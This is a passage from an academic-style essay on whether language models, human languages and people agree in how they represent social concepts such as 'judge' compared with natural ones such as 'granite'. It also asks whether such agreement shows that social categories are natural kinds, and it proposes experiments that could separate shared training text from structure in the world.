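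Murphy and Brostow also controlled for two simpler explanations of the agreement between models. Using a version of CKA that corrects for chance, they found an average CKA of 0.78 between models' word directions in the late layers. It fell to 0.57 when they gave the layers random weights but kept the trained weights that turn the last hidden state into words, so both the layers and the final word weights contribute to the agreement. It fell only to 0.72 when they removed what word co-occurrence statistics could predict, so those statistics don't account for most of the agreement. The agreement stopped rising once models had about a billion weights, which is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that global similarity grows little with ability.

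Transferring a hidden state for a specific question between models is less reliable than transferring a general direction. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to convert one model's hidden state for a question into another's. For three pairs of models, he compared the converted state with 20 questions, and it was closest to the right one in 45% to 50% of cases. He then inserted the converted state while the second model was writing. The output matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials for one pair and in none for the other two. The test was small and two of the models were heavily compressed, but it shows that a good match between hidden states may have no effect on the output.

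### Which tests involved social, legal or moral concepts

Few of these tests involved concepts like *judge*. Sadeghi and Becker used truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", and Murphy and Brostow's figures are averages over general vocabulary. Huang and colleagues included fairness and harmfulness, but they scored fairness by the share of outputs that contained gendered terms such as *women* or *female*, so they could have missed an unfair answer that used no such term. Steering Llama 2 with its own direction lowered this share from 98% to 56%, and directions from the other models lowered it to 64% and 54%. Steering Qwen2 with its own direction raised the share from 44% to 50%.

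Evidence about harmfulness is similarly hard to interpret, because a model that gives harmful answers may only have stopped refusing requests, not changed what it treats as harmful. Lee and colleagues transferred directions for toxic language and for behaviors such as refusal, but only between models of the same family, which probably shared much of their training text.

The evidence on moral concepts comes mostly from repeating the same experiment on different models with the same labels. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), models reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps, and another language model rated how much each step relied on each of five ethical theories, including Kantian duty and utilitarianism. Probes trained separately on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted these ratings somewhat more accurately than assuming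 each model's usual mix of theories. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen. The two models may therefore handle the theories at different depths, but separate probes can't show whether the models relate the theories to one another in the same way.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, detected toxic and harmful text in both Llama and Gemma models, but trained separate detectors for each. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a direction for moral content raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in all 14 models tested, but it also used a separate direction for each model. Yu and colleagues came closer to measuring shared relations because they compared moral foundations with one another as well as with a control. Loyalty and authority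 were hard to tell apart in every model, but five foundations give only ten distances to compare.

The role data would allow a better test. A researcher could use job titles alone to compute the 2,775 distances between the 75 roles in the Granularity Axis study, once in Qwen and once in Llama, and then correlate the two sets. A high correlation might still mean only that both models separate large-scale roles from small-scale ones, just as the four-word example shows only that both separate legal roles from natural things. She could check this by shuffling the roles within each level of scale, which keeps the agreement about scale and destroys any other agreement. If the real correlation is clearly higher than the shuffled ones, and higher than in untrained copies of the models, the two models share more than an ordering by scale.

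Legal status would also need a transfer test. The researcher could use neutral text to fit a map from Llama's activations to Qwen's, convert Llama's probe for a binding contract with that map, and apply it in Qwen to the stories about the authorized officer, the impostor and the repealed statute. She could then repeat the steering test in Qwen using Llama's mean difference between binding and non-binding stories.

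## Do models, languages and people agree less about social concepts than about natural ones?

People, languages and language models should agree more about *granite* than about *judge* if meaning depends on the physical world for *granite* but on convention for *judge*. Granite is the same rock in Peru and Norway, but the two countries appoint judges under different laws. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, give three reasons to expect people to agree more about natural concepts. Natural things provide shared physical examples, people learn about them through the senses, and people tend to believe that natural kinds have a hidden essence. Social concepts depend more on language and convention, which leaves more room for differences.

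The prediction is less clear for language models, because a model trained only on text has no sensory experience of granite. Text may even describe judges more fully than it describes granite. Statutes and court opinions spell out what a judge may do, while writers seldom explain how granite feels because readers already know. Two models trained on similar text might therefore agree as much about *judge* as about *granite*, or more.

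### Abstract concepts and social concepts

Many studies compare concrete words with abstract ones, but a concept can be abstract without being social. *Justice* is both, while *entropy* is abstract but not social. *Chess* is a social concept that is fairly concrete, since people can see and handle the board and pieces.

| | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | granite, otter | entropy, gravity |
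| Social | chess, banknote | justice, citizenship |

A study that ignores this difference can find a natural advantage that doesn't exist. Suppose agreement is 0.8 for every concrete word and 0.6 for every abstract one, whether or not the word is social. If 90% of the natural words in the study are concrete, but only 30% of the social ones, the averages are

natural: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78

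social: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66

The gap of 0.12 comes entirely from concreteness.

### Models and people on abstract words

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models with two experiments that psychologists had already run on people. Participants read a word and list the properties, situations or associations that come to mind. For *art*, someone might list paintings, creativity and a feeling of awe. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories, which in the first experiment were sensory and motor properties, emotions and other internal states, social properties, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers correlated how often each word drew such answers from a model with how often it drew them from people, then averaged the four correlations.

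In the first experiment, which used 293 abstract nouns, the best model scored 0.38, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. In the second, which used 235 abstract words, the figures were 0.37 and about 0.92. Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned internal states less. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

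The human figures set a very high standard because they compare group averages, which smooth out the differences between individuals. If two people's answers correlate at *r* on average, the averages of two groups of *n* people correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The second experiment collected nearly 50,000 properties for 354 words. Each person listed about five per word, so each word had roughly 28 participants. With that many participants, a group correlation of 0.92 implies that the correlation between two people's answers, *r*, is only about 0.29, and that one person's answers would correlate with the group average at about 0.5. The best model is therefore much closer to a typical individual than the gap between 0.37 and 0.92 suggests. However, comparing models with an individual favors the models, because each model listed 50 properties per word over ten runs, while a person listed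 only five.

The second experiment also included 119 concrete words. All 21 models agreed with people more about these than about the abstract words, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.26. The correlation between groups of people was 0.92 for both sets, so the average gap between human agreement and model agreement was 0.48 for concrete words and 0.66 for abstract ones. Most of the gap therefore remains for concrete words, although Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that it is specific to abstract concepts.

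These results concern abstractness, but the first experiment also offers indirect evidence about social content. In 16 of the 21 models, agreement with people was highest for social properties, which is some evidence against the view that models and people agree least about social matters. The evidence is indirect because a word such as *adventure* can bring companions to mind without naming a social concept.

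Models did much better in a third experiment, which asked them directly to rate how strongly 751 nouns related to 14 dimensions, including color, morality and social content. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. The low scores in the first two experiments therefore reflect what models mention unprompted, which may be less than what they represent.

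### How much concreteness contributes

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, measured how much of the agreement between models and people depends on concreteness. Forty people saw German nouns three at a time, such as the words for *body*, *face* and *figure*, and picked the odd one out. Their answers to all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns gave a distance for every pair. The rank correlations between these distances and those in five older models, including BERT and GPT-2, ranged from 0.14 to 0.53. Removing the part of each model's word lists that concreteness could predict lowered the correlations by 20.6% on average, whereas removing word frequency, length or similarity in spelling lowered them by less than 8%.

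Both models and people therefore separate concrete words from abstract ones. This doesn't show that they agree more about the concrete words, which would require comparing them separately within each group of words. The size of the drop also depends on the choice of nouns. Iaia and colleagues took all 40 from one cluster of related words and deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones, so concreteness varied more than other aspects of meaning. Similarly, when researchers built a list of social roles around scale, scale was the main dimension.

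A study of everyday objects provides some evidence that models don't generally agree with people more about natural things than about human-made ones. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) had 77 open models judge which of two objects was more similar to a third. It then compared the arrangement of 128 objects built from these judgments with one built from people's judgments. Models agreed with people more about furniture and containers than about animals and food, and more about objects that people rated as more concrete.

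If models and people generally agreed more about natural things, they should have agreed more about animals than about furniture. But a chair is an artifact, not a social status, and its shape and use constrain how people think of it much as an animal's body does. The people in this study also judged pictures, while the models read words. A picture of a lion shows its fur, teeth and posture, but the word does not, which may have lowered agreement about animals in particular.

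### How far people share definitions

Durstewitz and Buehler tested the prediction on people. They asked 125 participants to define nine concepts in 100 to 150 characters each, beginning with a phrase such as "A plant is". They removed the opening phrase and used a text encoder to turn each definition into a list of numbers. A concept's sharedness is (1 + *c*) / 2, where *c* is the average cosine between the lists for two people's definitions.

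| | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | plant 0.787 | flower 0.814 | rose 0.846 |
| Artifact | clothing 0.809 | jacket 0.847 | blazer 0.833 |
| Social | game 0.789 | board game 0.815 | chess 0.822 |

The paper reports no advantage for natural kinds. This is true of the broad and intermediate concepts, where the natural and social scores are almost equal. But *rose* scored 0.024 higher than *chess*, and their 95% confidence intervals (0.837 to 0.855 and 0.813 to 0.832) don't overlap.

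The difference between *rose* and *chess* is larger than it looks, because even unrelated definitions score well above zero. Definitions of *rose* and *jacket* had an average cosine of 0.330, which would be 0.665 on the sharedness scale, so the difference is about 13% of the distance from 0.665 to the score for *rose*. Still, artifacts had the highest average, and a concept's specificity generally mattered more than whether it was natural.

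Each cell contains only one concept, so any peculiarity of roses or chess could explain the gap between them. The three social concepts are also all games. Chess has written rules that are the same almost everywhere, so convention defines it unusually well. Concepts such as *judge*, *citizen* or *wife* might give quite different results.

The method also measures people's concepts only indirectly, through what they wrote and how the encoder represents it. Two people could define *game* in nearly the same words but disagree about whether bullfighting is one. In a separate task, participants chose which of two examples better matched their idea of each concept. A participant's own definition predicted the choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

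### Comparing 81 languages

A much larger comparison seems to have found the opposite of what was predicted. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, studied 196 words in 81 languages. The words came from Swadesh lists, which linguists use to compare basic vocabulary. They ran each word through two multilingual models, computed the distances between words within each language, and compared the rankings of those distances for every pair of languages. The table shows their results, converted to rank correlations.

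| Group of words | Examples | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-Cultural | green, four, long, wash | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Grammar & Function | this, who, many, near | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Biological Core | liver, vomit, wife, mother | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Nature & Motion | river, snake, swim, walk | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Agreement was higher for "Socio-Cultural" words than for "Nature & Motion" words in both models, even when the researchers grouped the words differently. But the "Socio-Cultural" group consists mostly of colors, numbers, sizes, textures and physical actions such as *wash* and *throw*, and hardly any of these words depend on an institution. Many of them form series or opposites, such as *one* and *two* or *wet* and *dry*, which may give them similar relations in any language. Wang and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Bill Thompson and colleagues that also found more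 agreement between languages about number and quantity than about natural kinds.

The five kinship words (*child*, *wife*, *husband*, *mother* and *father*) are the closest on the list to social roles. They are in the "Biological Core" group with *liver* and *vomit*, and the study gives no separate result for them. Such a result would rest on only ten pairwise distances. *Wife* and *husband* are the only words on the list that name a legal status, so the study hardly tests whether languages agree about social concepts.

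All the correlations are low, perhaps partly because the models were given each word without a sentence around it. Each model had also been trained on all the languages together, which could make the languages look more alike than they are. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, avoided this second problem by using separate models for English, Chinese and French. Each model was given *The Little Prince* in its own language. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The average correlation was 0.115 above the level for untrained models, so models with no training language in common still shared some structure. However, this figure is an average over all the sentences, so it doesn't show whether the models were more alike on natural concepts, such as the story's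 baobabs, than on social ones, such as its king.

### Agreement in value choices

Models agree most closely when making choices that reflect values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question had four options, each reflecting a different one of Schwartz's ten values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each of ten American and Chinese models chose each value, giving each model a profile of ten numbers. The profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

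Two such profiles can match even if the models disagree about many situations. For example, if two models each choose the security option in 10 of 100 situations, but never in the same ones, both profiles show 10% for security.

The contrast with people is also partly due to sample size. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions several times, while each person answered about 107. With so few answers, chance would typically shift each percentage in a person's profile by about 3 points. Averaged over 47 people, the human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. Models and people may therefore just be picking the same options as good advice.

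Even if the models agreed on every question, they could have reached their answers in different ways. Li and colleagues found, for instance, that after models were trained to judge moral cases more as people do, their hidden states arranged moral categories in almost the same way as before. The ten models in the scenario study also answered a standard questionnaire about their values, and their answers correlated at only 0.32 with their choices in the scenarios. That study has no comparable questions about natural concepts, so it can't test whether agreement about values is unusually high or low.

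### A matched comparison

None of these studies compares matched natural and social concepts across models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a method that would suit this comparison. They gave 67 models definitions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word (*moon*). They then measured the distances between each model's hidden states for everyday objects and compared these distances across models. The distances were similar among models that correctly named over 70% of the objects, while the weakest models differed more from one another.

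A researcher could define *judge* and *citizenship* as easily as *granite* and *entropy*. She might choose 40 words for each of four groups: concrete natural, abstract natural, concrete social and abstract social. The two concrete groups should have similar concreteness ratings, word frequencies and numbers of meanings, and so should the two abstract groups. Frequency matters because agreement between models can depend on how common a word is. Bangachev and colleagues found more agreement about common words, but Iaia and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found less agreement about very frequent ones.

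The groups also need the same internal organization, such as five families of eight words each. Otherwise, models would probably agree more about a natural group that mixed rocks with birds than about a social group drawn entirely from courts. For each group, the researcher would measure the distances between words in every model and correlate them between each pair of models. The researcher would then compare natural with social words, separately for concrete and abstract ones. Untrained copies of the models would again serve as a control. People could judge the same words in an odd-one-out task.

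Models can agree because they share training text, so the researcher should compare models trained on different languages, as Zada and colleagues did, as well as pairs of English models. If convention fixes social concepts, changing the language should lower agreement more for social words than for natural ones. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 for natural words and from 0.80 to 0.55 for social words would support this prediction, even though the English models agreed equally well about both.

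The definitions for this comparison should come from dictionaries written in each language. Translating an English definition of *judge* into Chinese would give the Chinese model an English convention, and could hide the difference the researcher is looking for.

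## Does agreement between models show that social categories are natural kinds?

Suppose a researcher runs the matched comparison and finds that separately trained models, including ones trained in different languages, place *judge* in much the same position among other concepts. Whether this agreement shows that the category marks a real division in the world, as gold does in chemistry, depends on why the models agree and on what counts as a natural kind.

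### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would make agreement between models evidence that social categories are natural kinds. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claims that the information about a thing that matters far away from it is much simpler than the thing itself, and that these simple summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. He also claims that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

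A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, for example, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. More generally, let *X* be the full state of one part of the world and *Y* the state of a distant part. A summary *f*(*X*) is a good abstraction if

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

so that nothing else about *X* helps to predict *Y*. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth explains that noise destroys most information as it spreads. Any mind that cares about distant things therefore has to rely on the little that survives.

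Legal statuses fit this definition well. A prison warden 200 miles from the courthouse needs to know that a judge sentenced a man to ten years, but not what tone of voice the judge used. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives two conditions that guarantee that one agent can translate another's concept. First, the concept must account for the connections between observations. If a clerk already knows that Ruiz is a judge, hearing strangers call her "Your Honor" doesn't help the clerk predict whether the police will act on her warrant. Second, the concept must be recoverable when some observations are missing. If someone has lost the court register, the clerk can still learn Ruiz's status from the payroll, because institutions deliberately create this redundancy.

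However, both conditions depend on the learner's data, which for a language model is text. In a collection of fairy tales, *witch* might meet both, because it connects broomsticks, cauldrons and curses, and a reader can recognize a witch from any of them.

Wentworth also distinguishes the things people value from human values themselves. Under the hypothesis, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. The hypothesis doesn't cover how people rank or weigh these things, and Wentworth is much less certain that this is a natural abstraction too. Models could therefore agree about what a judge is without agreeing about when a judge is unfair. AISafety.info, an introductory site, suggests that niceness and property rights might be natural abstractions, but that a specific ethical system, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, probably isn't.

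### An argument in three steps

With this hypothesis in the background, the argument from agreement to natural kinds runs as follows:

1. Separately trained models share structure for a social concept, such as *judge*.
2. The best explanation is structure in the world, rather than shared text, similar architectures or the researchers' labels.
3. Structure that different learners recover, and that supports inference, marks a natural kind.

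Therefore, *judge* marks a natural kind.

The evidence for the first premise is still limited, since most tests of shared structure used general vocabulary or concepts such as truthfulness. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that image and text models agree about broad categories but organize the items within each category differently. If language models agreed about social concepts only to that extent, they might all separate legal roles from trees but relate judges to magistrates and prosecutors in different ways. That agreement would at most support the claim that *legal role* is a natural kind. Better experiments could establish the first premise, so the rest of the argument is worth examining.

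### Other explanations for the agreement

Two of the rival explanations are fairly easy to test. If architecture alone produces the agreement, untrained copies of the models should agree as well. Whether they do seems to depend on the measure. In Usama and Chang's study, untrained models agreed more than trained ones, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compared displacements between items, found almost no agreement between untrained models. To rule out agreement produced by shared labels, researchers can compare distances between concepts instead of training a probe on the same labels in every model.

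Shared text is much harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement. *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code. It describes how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They divided collections such as Shakespeare's works into 80 blocks and trained pairs of small language models on sets that shared anywhere from none to all of their text. The more text two models shared, the more similar their hidden states became. In image classifiers trained on identical pictures, similarity also rose when the models learned more similar tasks. The paper reports the strongest association when both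 data and tasks overlapped, but it measures how reliably overlap predicts similarity, not how much similarity it adds.

Removing all duplicate documents would not eliminate the influence of shared usage. Two models trained on different halves of Shakespeare's works share no training text, but they learn from the same author. Similarly, two models trained on different newspapers learn from journalists who describe judges in much the same way.

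Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. They take this as evidence against convergence on reality, which should be strongest where models succeed. But a model can represent a question correctly and still fail to answer it. The scores are also hard to interpret because each group had only about 200 problems. With so few, two unrelated models with 3,000 coordinates would score about 0.94, by the formula for random hidden states.

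### How much does agreement change the odds?

An illustrative calculation shows why shared usage matters so much. Suppose models would agree about *judge* with probability 0.95 if institutions sustain a real cluster of traits, and with probability 0.90 if the models only copy common usage. Observing agreement then multiplies the odds of a real cluster by

0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06

If the probability of a real cluster was 50% beforehand, agreement between models raises it only to 51.4%. The increase is small because agreement is expected under both explanations.

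Adding more models strengthens the evidence only modestly. If ten models agreed independently, each agreement would multiply the odds by 1.06, for a total of about 1.7. But models trained on much the same text are not independent, and the tenth may add almost nothing to the first nine.

A defender of the argument can reply that this contrast is misleading for social concepts, because usage helps sustain institutions. A governor's commission helps make someone a judge, but she remains one partly because people call her a judge. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly suggested that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. *Permanent resident*, for example, may have been arbitrary when a legislature invented it, but once border guards and employers use the category, anyone who wants to predict who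 can cross the border or take a job needs it too.

This reply is largely right, so text can be direct evidence about a social kind. Suppose the probability that a large archive contains commissions, payrolls and written judgments is 0.9 if a country has judges and 0.01 if judges exist only in its stories. Finding such documents then multiplies the odds that the country has judges by 90.

However, this evidence comes from the documents, which a historian could read without any model. If the text were the same, models trained only on it would agree just as much whatever the courts were like. Their agreement can reveal a pattern in the documents that no reader had noticed, and it can show that the pattern isn't an accident of one training run. But it can't provide more evidence about judges than the documents contain. The documents themselves prove only that the institution exists, whereas *judge*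 is a kind in Boyd's sense only if judges share traits beyond those the law gives them.

### From convergence to a single reality

Two papers from 2026 criticize drawing conclusions about reality from the structure that models share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) responds to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis by arguing that similarity between hidden states can't show what those states represent.

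Their main argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but also when she mistakes a horse for a dog in poor light, and whenever the right pattern of light reaches her eyes. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, dogs or horses in poor light, or a pattern of light. Likewise, a hidden state that is active for judges may also be active for actors who play judges and for the word *judge*. If two models have the same hidden state with the same triggers, comparing the distances between hidden states in each model won't show which of these it represents.

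Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does within the system. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a state can acquire content through learning if it helps the system succeed at something. Base models are a difficult case because training rewards them for predicting text, so the function of a *judge* state might be to track how people use the word. An AI agent that files motions and learns from the courts' responses would more plausibly represent judges, because its success would depend on what judges do.

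Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' calibrated results, but the philosophical objection would apply even if two models matched perfectly. They conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that representations share a structure, but distinguish this from the stronger claims that the structure is accurate and that it captures the fundamental level of reality. Their clearest counterexample is *dragon*. The word is close to *serpent* and *monster* in English, and its Portuguese counterpart is close to *serpente* and *monstro*, although dragons don't exist. They propose that the shared structure comes from patterns in human experience, which people pass on to the texts and images they create.

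Several of their other arguments, such as the one that lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one, concern only the fundamental level of reality. These arguments don't count against social kinds, because a kind need not be fundamental. Biological species are Boyd's central example, and they aren't part of fundamental physics either. The dragon example is relevant, though, because it shows that models can share structure for a category with no members.

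### Do text statistics teach what belongs to a kind?

The third premise requires the shared structure to support inference. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024) tested whether language models learn a distinction that people make easily. People agree that airplanes have wings and that airplanes have passengers, but only the wings seem to belong to them because they are airplanes. On a scale from −3 to 3, adding "because they are airplanes" lowered people's rating of the statement about wings from 2.9 to 2.6, and of the one about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. Some psychologists have argued that people can't learn this distinction from associations alone.

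Hu and colleagues used 208 such statements. In six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, they measured the similarity between the hidden states for a thing and its property. Properties that belong to a kind had higher similarity, but they are also more common, and the difference largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for that. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions that people were asked. GPT-3.5's answers barely reflected the distinction (*p* = 0.04), while GPT-4's reflected it strongly (*p* < 0.00001).

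The study concludes that a system can, in principle, learn the distinction from language. GPT-4's success is good evidence for this, but the comparison with the older models is less informative because they were tested with a different method, and direct questions might bring out knowledge that similarity scores miss. GPT-4's training data may also have included psychology papers that explain the distinction, and its developers trained it to answer questions as well as to predict text.

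Even if a model makes this distinction perfectly, its judgments don't show which categories are natural kinds. Most people would accept that witches cast spells because they are witches, but witches aren't a natural kind. For *judge*, the test may even favor the wrong properties. Judges can issue warrants because they are judges, but the law makes this true, so on Khalidi's view it isn't a discovery. Properties like a guarded way of speaking in public are more interesting for Boyd's account, but the test would probably classify them as merely statistical.

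### Money, witch, race and marriage

The verdict on a social category also depends on the account of natural kinds.

| Category | Independent of minds, with an essence | Cluster maintained by a mechanism | Supports reliable inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No | Yes | Yes |
| Witch, in the sense of a person with magical powers | No | No | No |
| Person accused of witchcraft | No | Plausibly, in some places and periods | Yes, locally |
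| Race | No | Disputed | Yes, within a society |
| Marriage | No | Partly | Yes, mostly within a legal system |

Money is the strongest of these cases. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have no physical property in common, so money has no essence of the kind gold has. But people accept money because they expect others to accept it, and taxes and banking laws reinforce that expectation. As a result, people tend to save, quote prices and pay debts in the same currency. Money also supports inferences that don't come from legislation. For example, prices usually rise when a government prints money much faster than the economy grows.

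The category *witch* shows how the third premise can fail. In early modern Europe, many writers agreed that witches made pacts with the devil, flew to secret meetings and harmed their neighbors' cattle. Models trained separately on those writings would probably agree about *witch* and make the same inferences from it, such as that a woman who was a witch had attended the meetings. But nobody had these powers, so the inferences would reflect the writers' beliefs without being true of any group of people. The third premise is therefore plausible only if it requires inferences that are true of a category's members, and comparing models can't establish whether they are true.

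*Person accused of witchcraft*, on the other hand, is a real social category. Courts tried and executed such people, and in many regions most of them were women. Accusation, interrogation and confession under torture also formed a mechanism that added people to the category, because those who confessed often named others. Trial records document both the accused and the false beliefs about witches, so a model might represent both along a single direction. A researcher who found that direction in ten models would still have to work out which inferences from it were true.

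Race is more difficult because it has members, and in a given society it predicts a good deal about them. In the United States, race predicts household wealth, largely because of past and present discrimination. On Mallon's view, social mechanisms like discrimination could make race a kind, whereas Tsou would look for a biological mechanism. Racial boundaries also vary between countries, so a person whom Americans regard as Black may belong to a different category in Brazil. Agreement between models is especially weak evidence here because writers have repeated racial stereotypes for centuries. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that some words are "under social pressure to be bad abstractions", but doesn't name any. If models agree that members of a race share some trait, they may have learned a fact about the group or a common prejudice against it.

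Marriage combines a cluster of behaviors with rules that a government can change. Married couples tend to live together, share money and raise children, and affection, law and custom help keep these behaviors together. The legal definition is less stable. In Ohio, for example, same-sex couples couldn't legally marry until June 2015. Wentworth discusses a similar change in property law. American landowners traditionally owned all the space above their land, until airplanes made this impractical and the law changed. Wentworth thinks the concept of ownership stayed the same and people only corrected a poor definition of it.

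The everyday concept of marriage may describe something that exists independently of legal definitions, since a couple's shared life doesn't begin with a court ruling. This is less convincing for marriage as a legal status, because a court that redefines *marriage* changes who can inherit without a will, whereas a botanist who redefines *tree* doesn't change any trees. A model trained on texts from 2010 might describe married life well and still be wrong about which couples in Ohio are legally married now.

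### What disagreement between models would show

Agreement is weak evidence for a natural kind, but under the earlier probabilities, disagreement would be much stronger evidence against one. Models would disagree about *judge* with probability 0.05 if institutions sustain a real cluster and 0.10 if the models only copy usage, so observing disagreement would halve the odds of a real cluster.

This result holds only if the comparison almost never fails for other reasons. Suppose that 30% of comparisons show disagreement because the word is rare, the researchers chose the wrong layer, or one of the models is weak. The probabilities of disagreement become 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37. Disagreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.91.

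A learner can also lack a concept for a real kind. In Wentworth's example, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow because they have never seen any. Freiesleben notes that people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts for hunting that nobody understands today. Two learners can also find different real divisions in the same data. In another of Wentworth's examples, six clusters of points are arranged so that one method finds all six, while another finds two larger groups. Similarly, one model might correctly group judges with arbitrators because both settle disputes, and another might just as correctly group judges with police officers because both exercise state power.

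Models that represent institutions differently may each be correct. Durstewitz and Buehler cite neural evidence that social concepts account for a disproportionate share of the differences in how brains represent concepts. Some of those differences may reflect differences between people's societies. If American and French texts describe judges differently because the two countries select and train them differently, models trained on each should represent judges differently. Complete agreement would suggest that one model had learned the other country's convention, perhaps from translated novels and television scripts.

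### Tests that could separate the explanations

A good test needs a case where the two explanations predict different results. One way to create such a case is to alter the training texts. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides a method by separating a simulated world from the data that describe it. Models trained on entirely different tasks developed aligned representations of the same world, so shared structure in the world can produce agreement without shared tasks.

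A researcher could simulate a small country and write two kinds of text about it. Diaries, letters and party membership lists would record what people did, and newspaper columns would contain what people said about judges. She could then separately vary whether judges avoid party politics and whether the columns describe them as doing so.

| | Columns say that judges avoid politics | Columns don't mention it |
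|---|---|---|
| Judges avoid politics | Both explanations predict that models link the two. | Models link the two only if they track conduct. |
| Judges join parties as often as others | Models link the two only if they copy the columns. | Neither explanation predicts a link. |

Today's models usually fall in the top left cell, where both explanations predict the same result. Testing models in the top right and bottom left cells would distinguish between the two explanations. To rule out shared documents, the researcher could train each model on different diaries and columns from the same simulation.

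A second test would use societies that are absent from the training data. Ramidi and Scharp propose comparing models trained on entirely different cultural contexts, and comparing neural recordings from other primates with models trained on human text and images. For *judge*, a researcher could look for unpublished court archives from a society that the models' training texts don't describe. She could tell each model who settles disputes there and how they get the position, then ask it to predict other facts in the archive, such as whether these people come from wealthy families or accept gifts. Her description should avoid the word *judge*, which would introduce the conventions of familiar countries. If the predictions are accurate, the concept captures more than those conventions. If they fail, *judge* may still be a kind in the familiar countries.

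Laws that change after the models are trained allow a third test, because the training text can't describe the results. Suppose a country lowers the retirement age for judges from 75 to 65. A model that reads the new statute can deduce that no judge will be 70 just by applying the rule. If most of the older judges are men, the share of women should also rise, although the statute doesn't mention women. A researcher could record the models' predictions about this and about less obvious effects, such as how often courts send people to prison, and compare them with official statistics a few years later.

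If accurate predictions had probability 0.6 when models track the real cluster and 0.2 when they copy usage, a success would triple the odds that they track the cluster. About 20 independent agreements between models would provide the same amount of evidence. However, a model could work out some of the effects from the judges' ages alone, so the researcher should also give it the same figures for an invented occupation and count only the additional accuracy for judges. She should put the statute in the prompt instead of training the models on it, because some training tasks in the simulated-world study led models to store new entities separately from the ones they already knew. A model trained on the statute could therefore fail for a reason unrelated to judges.
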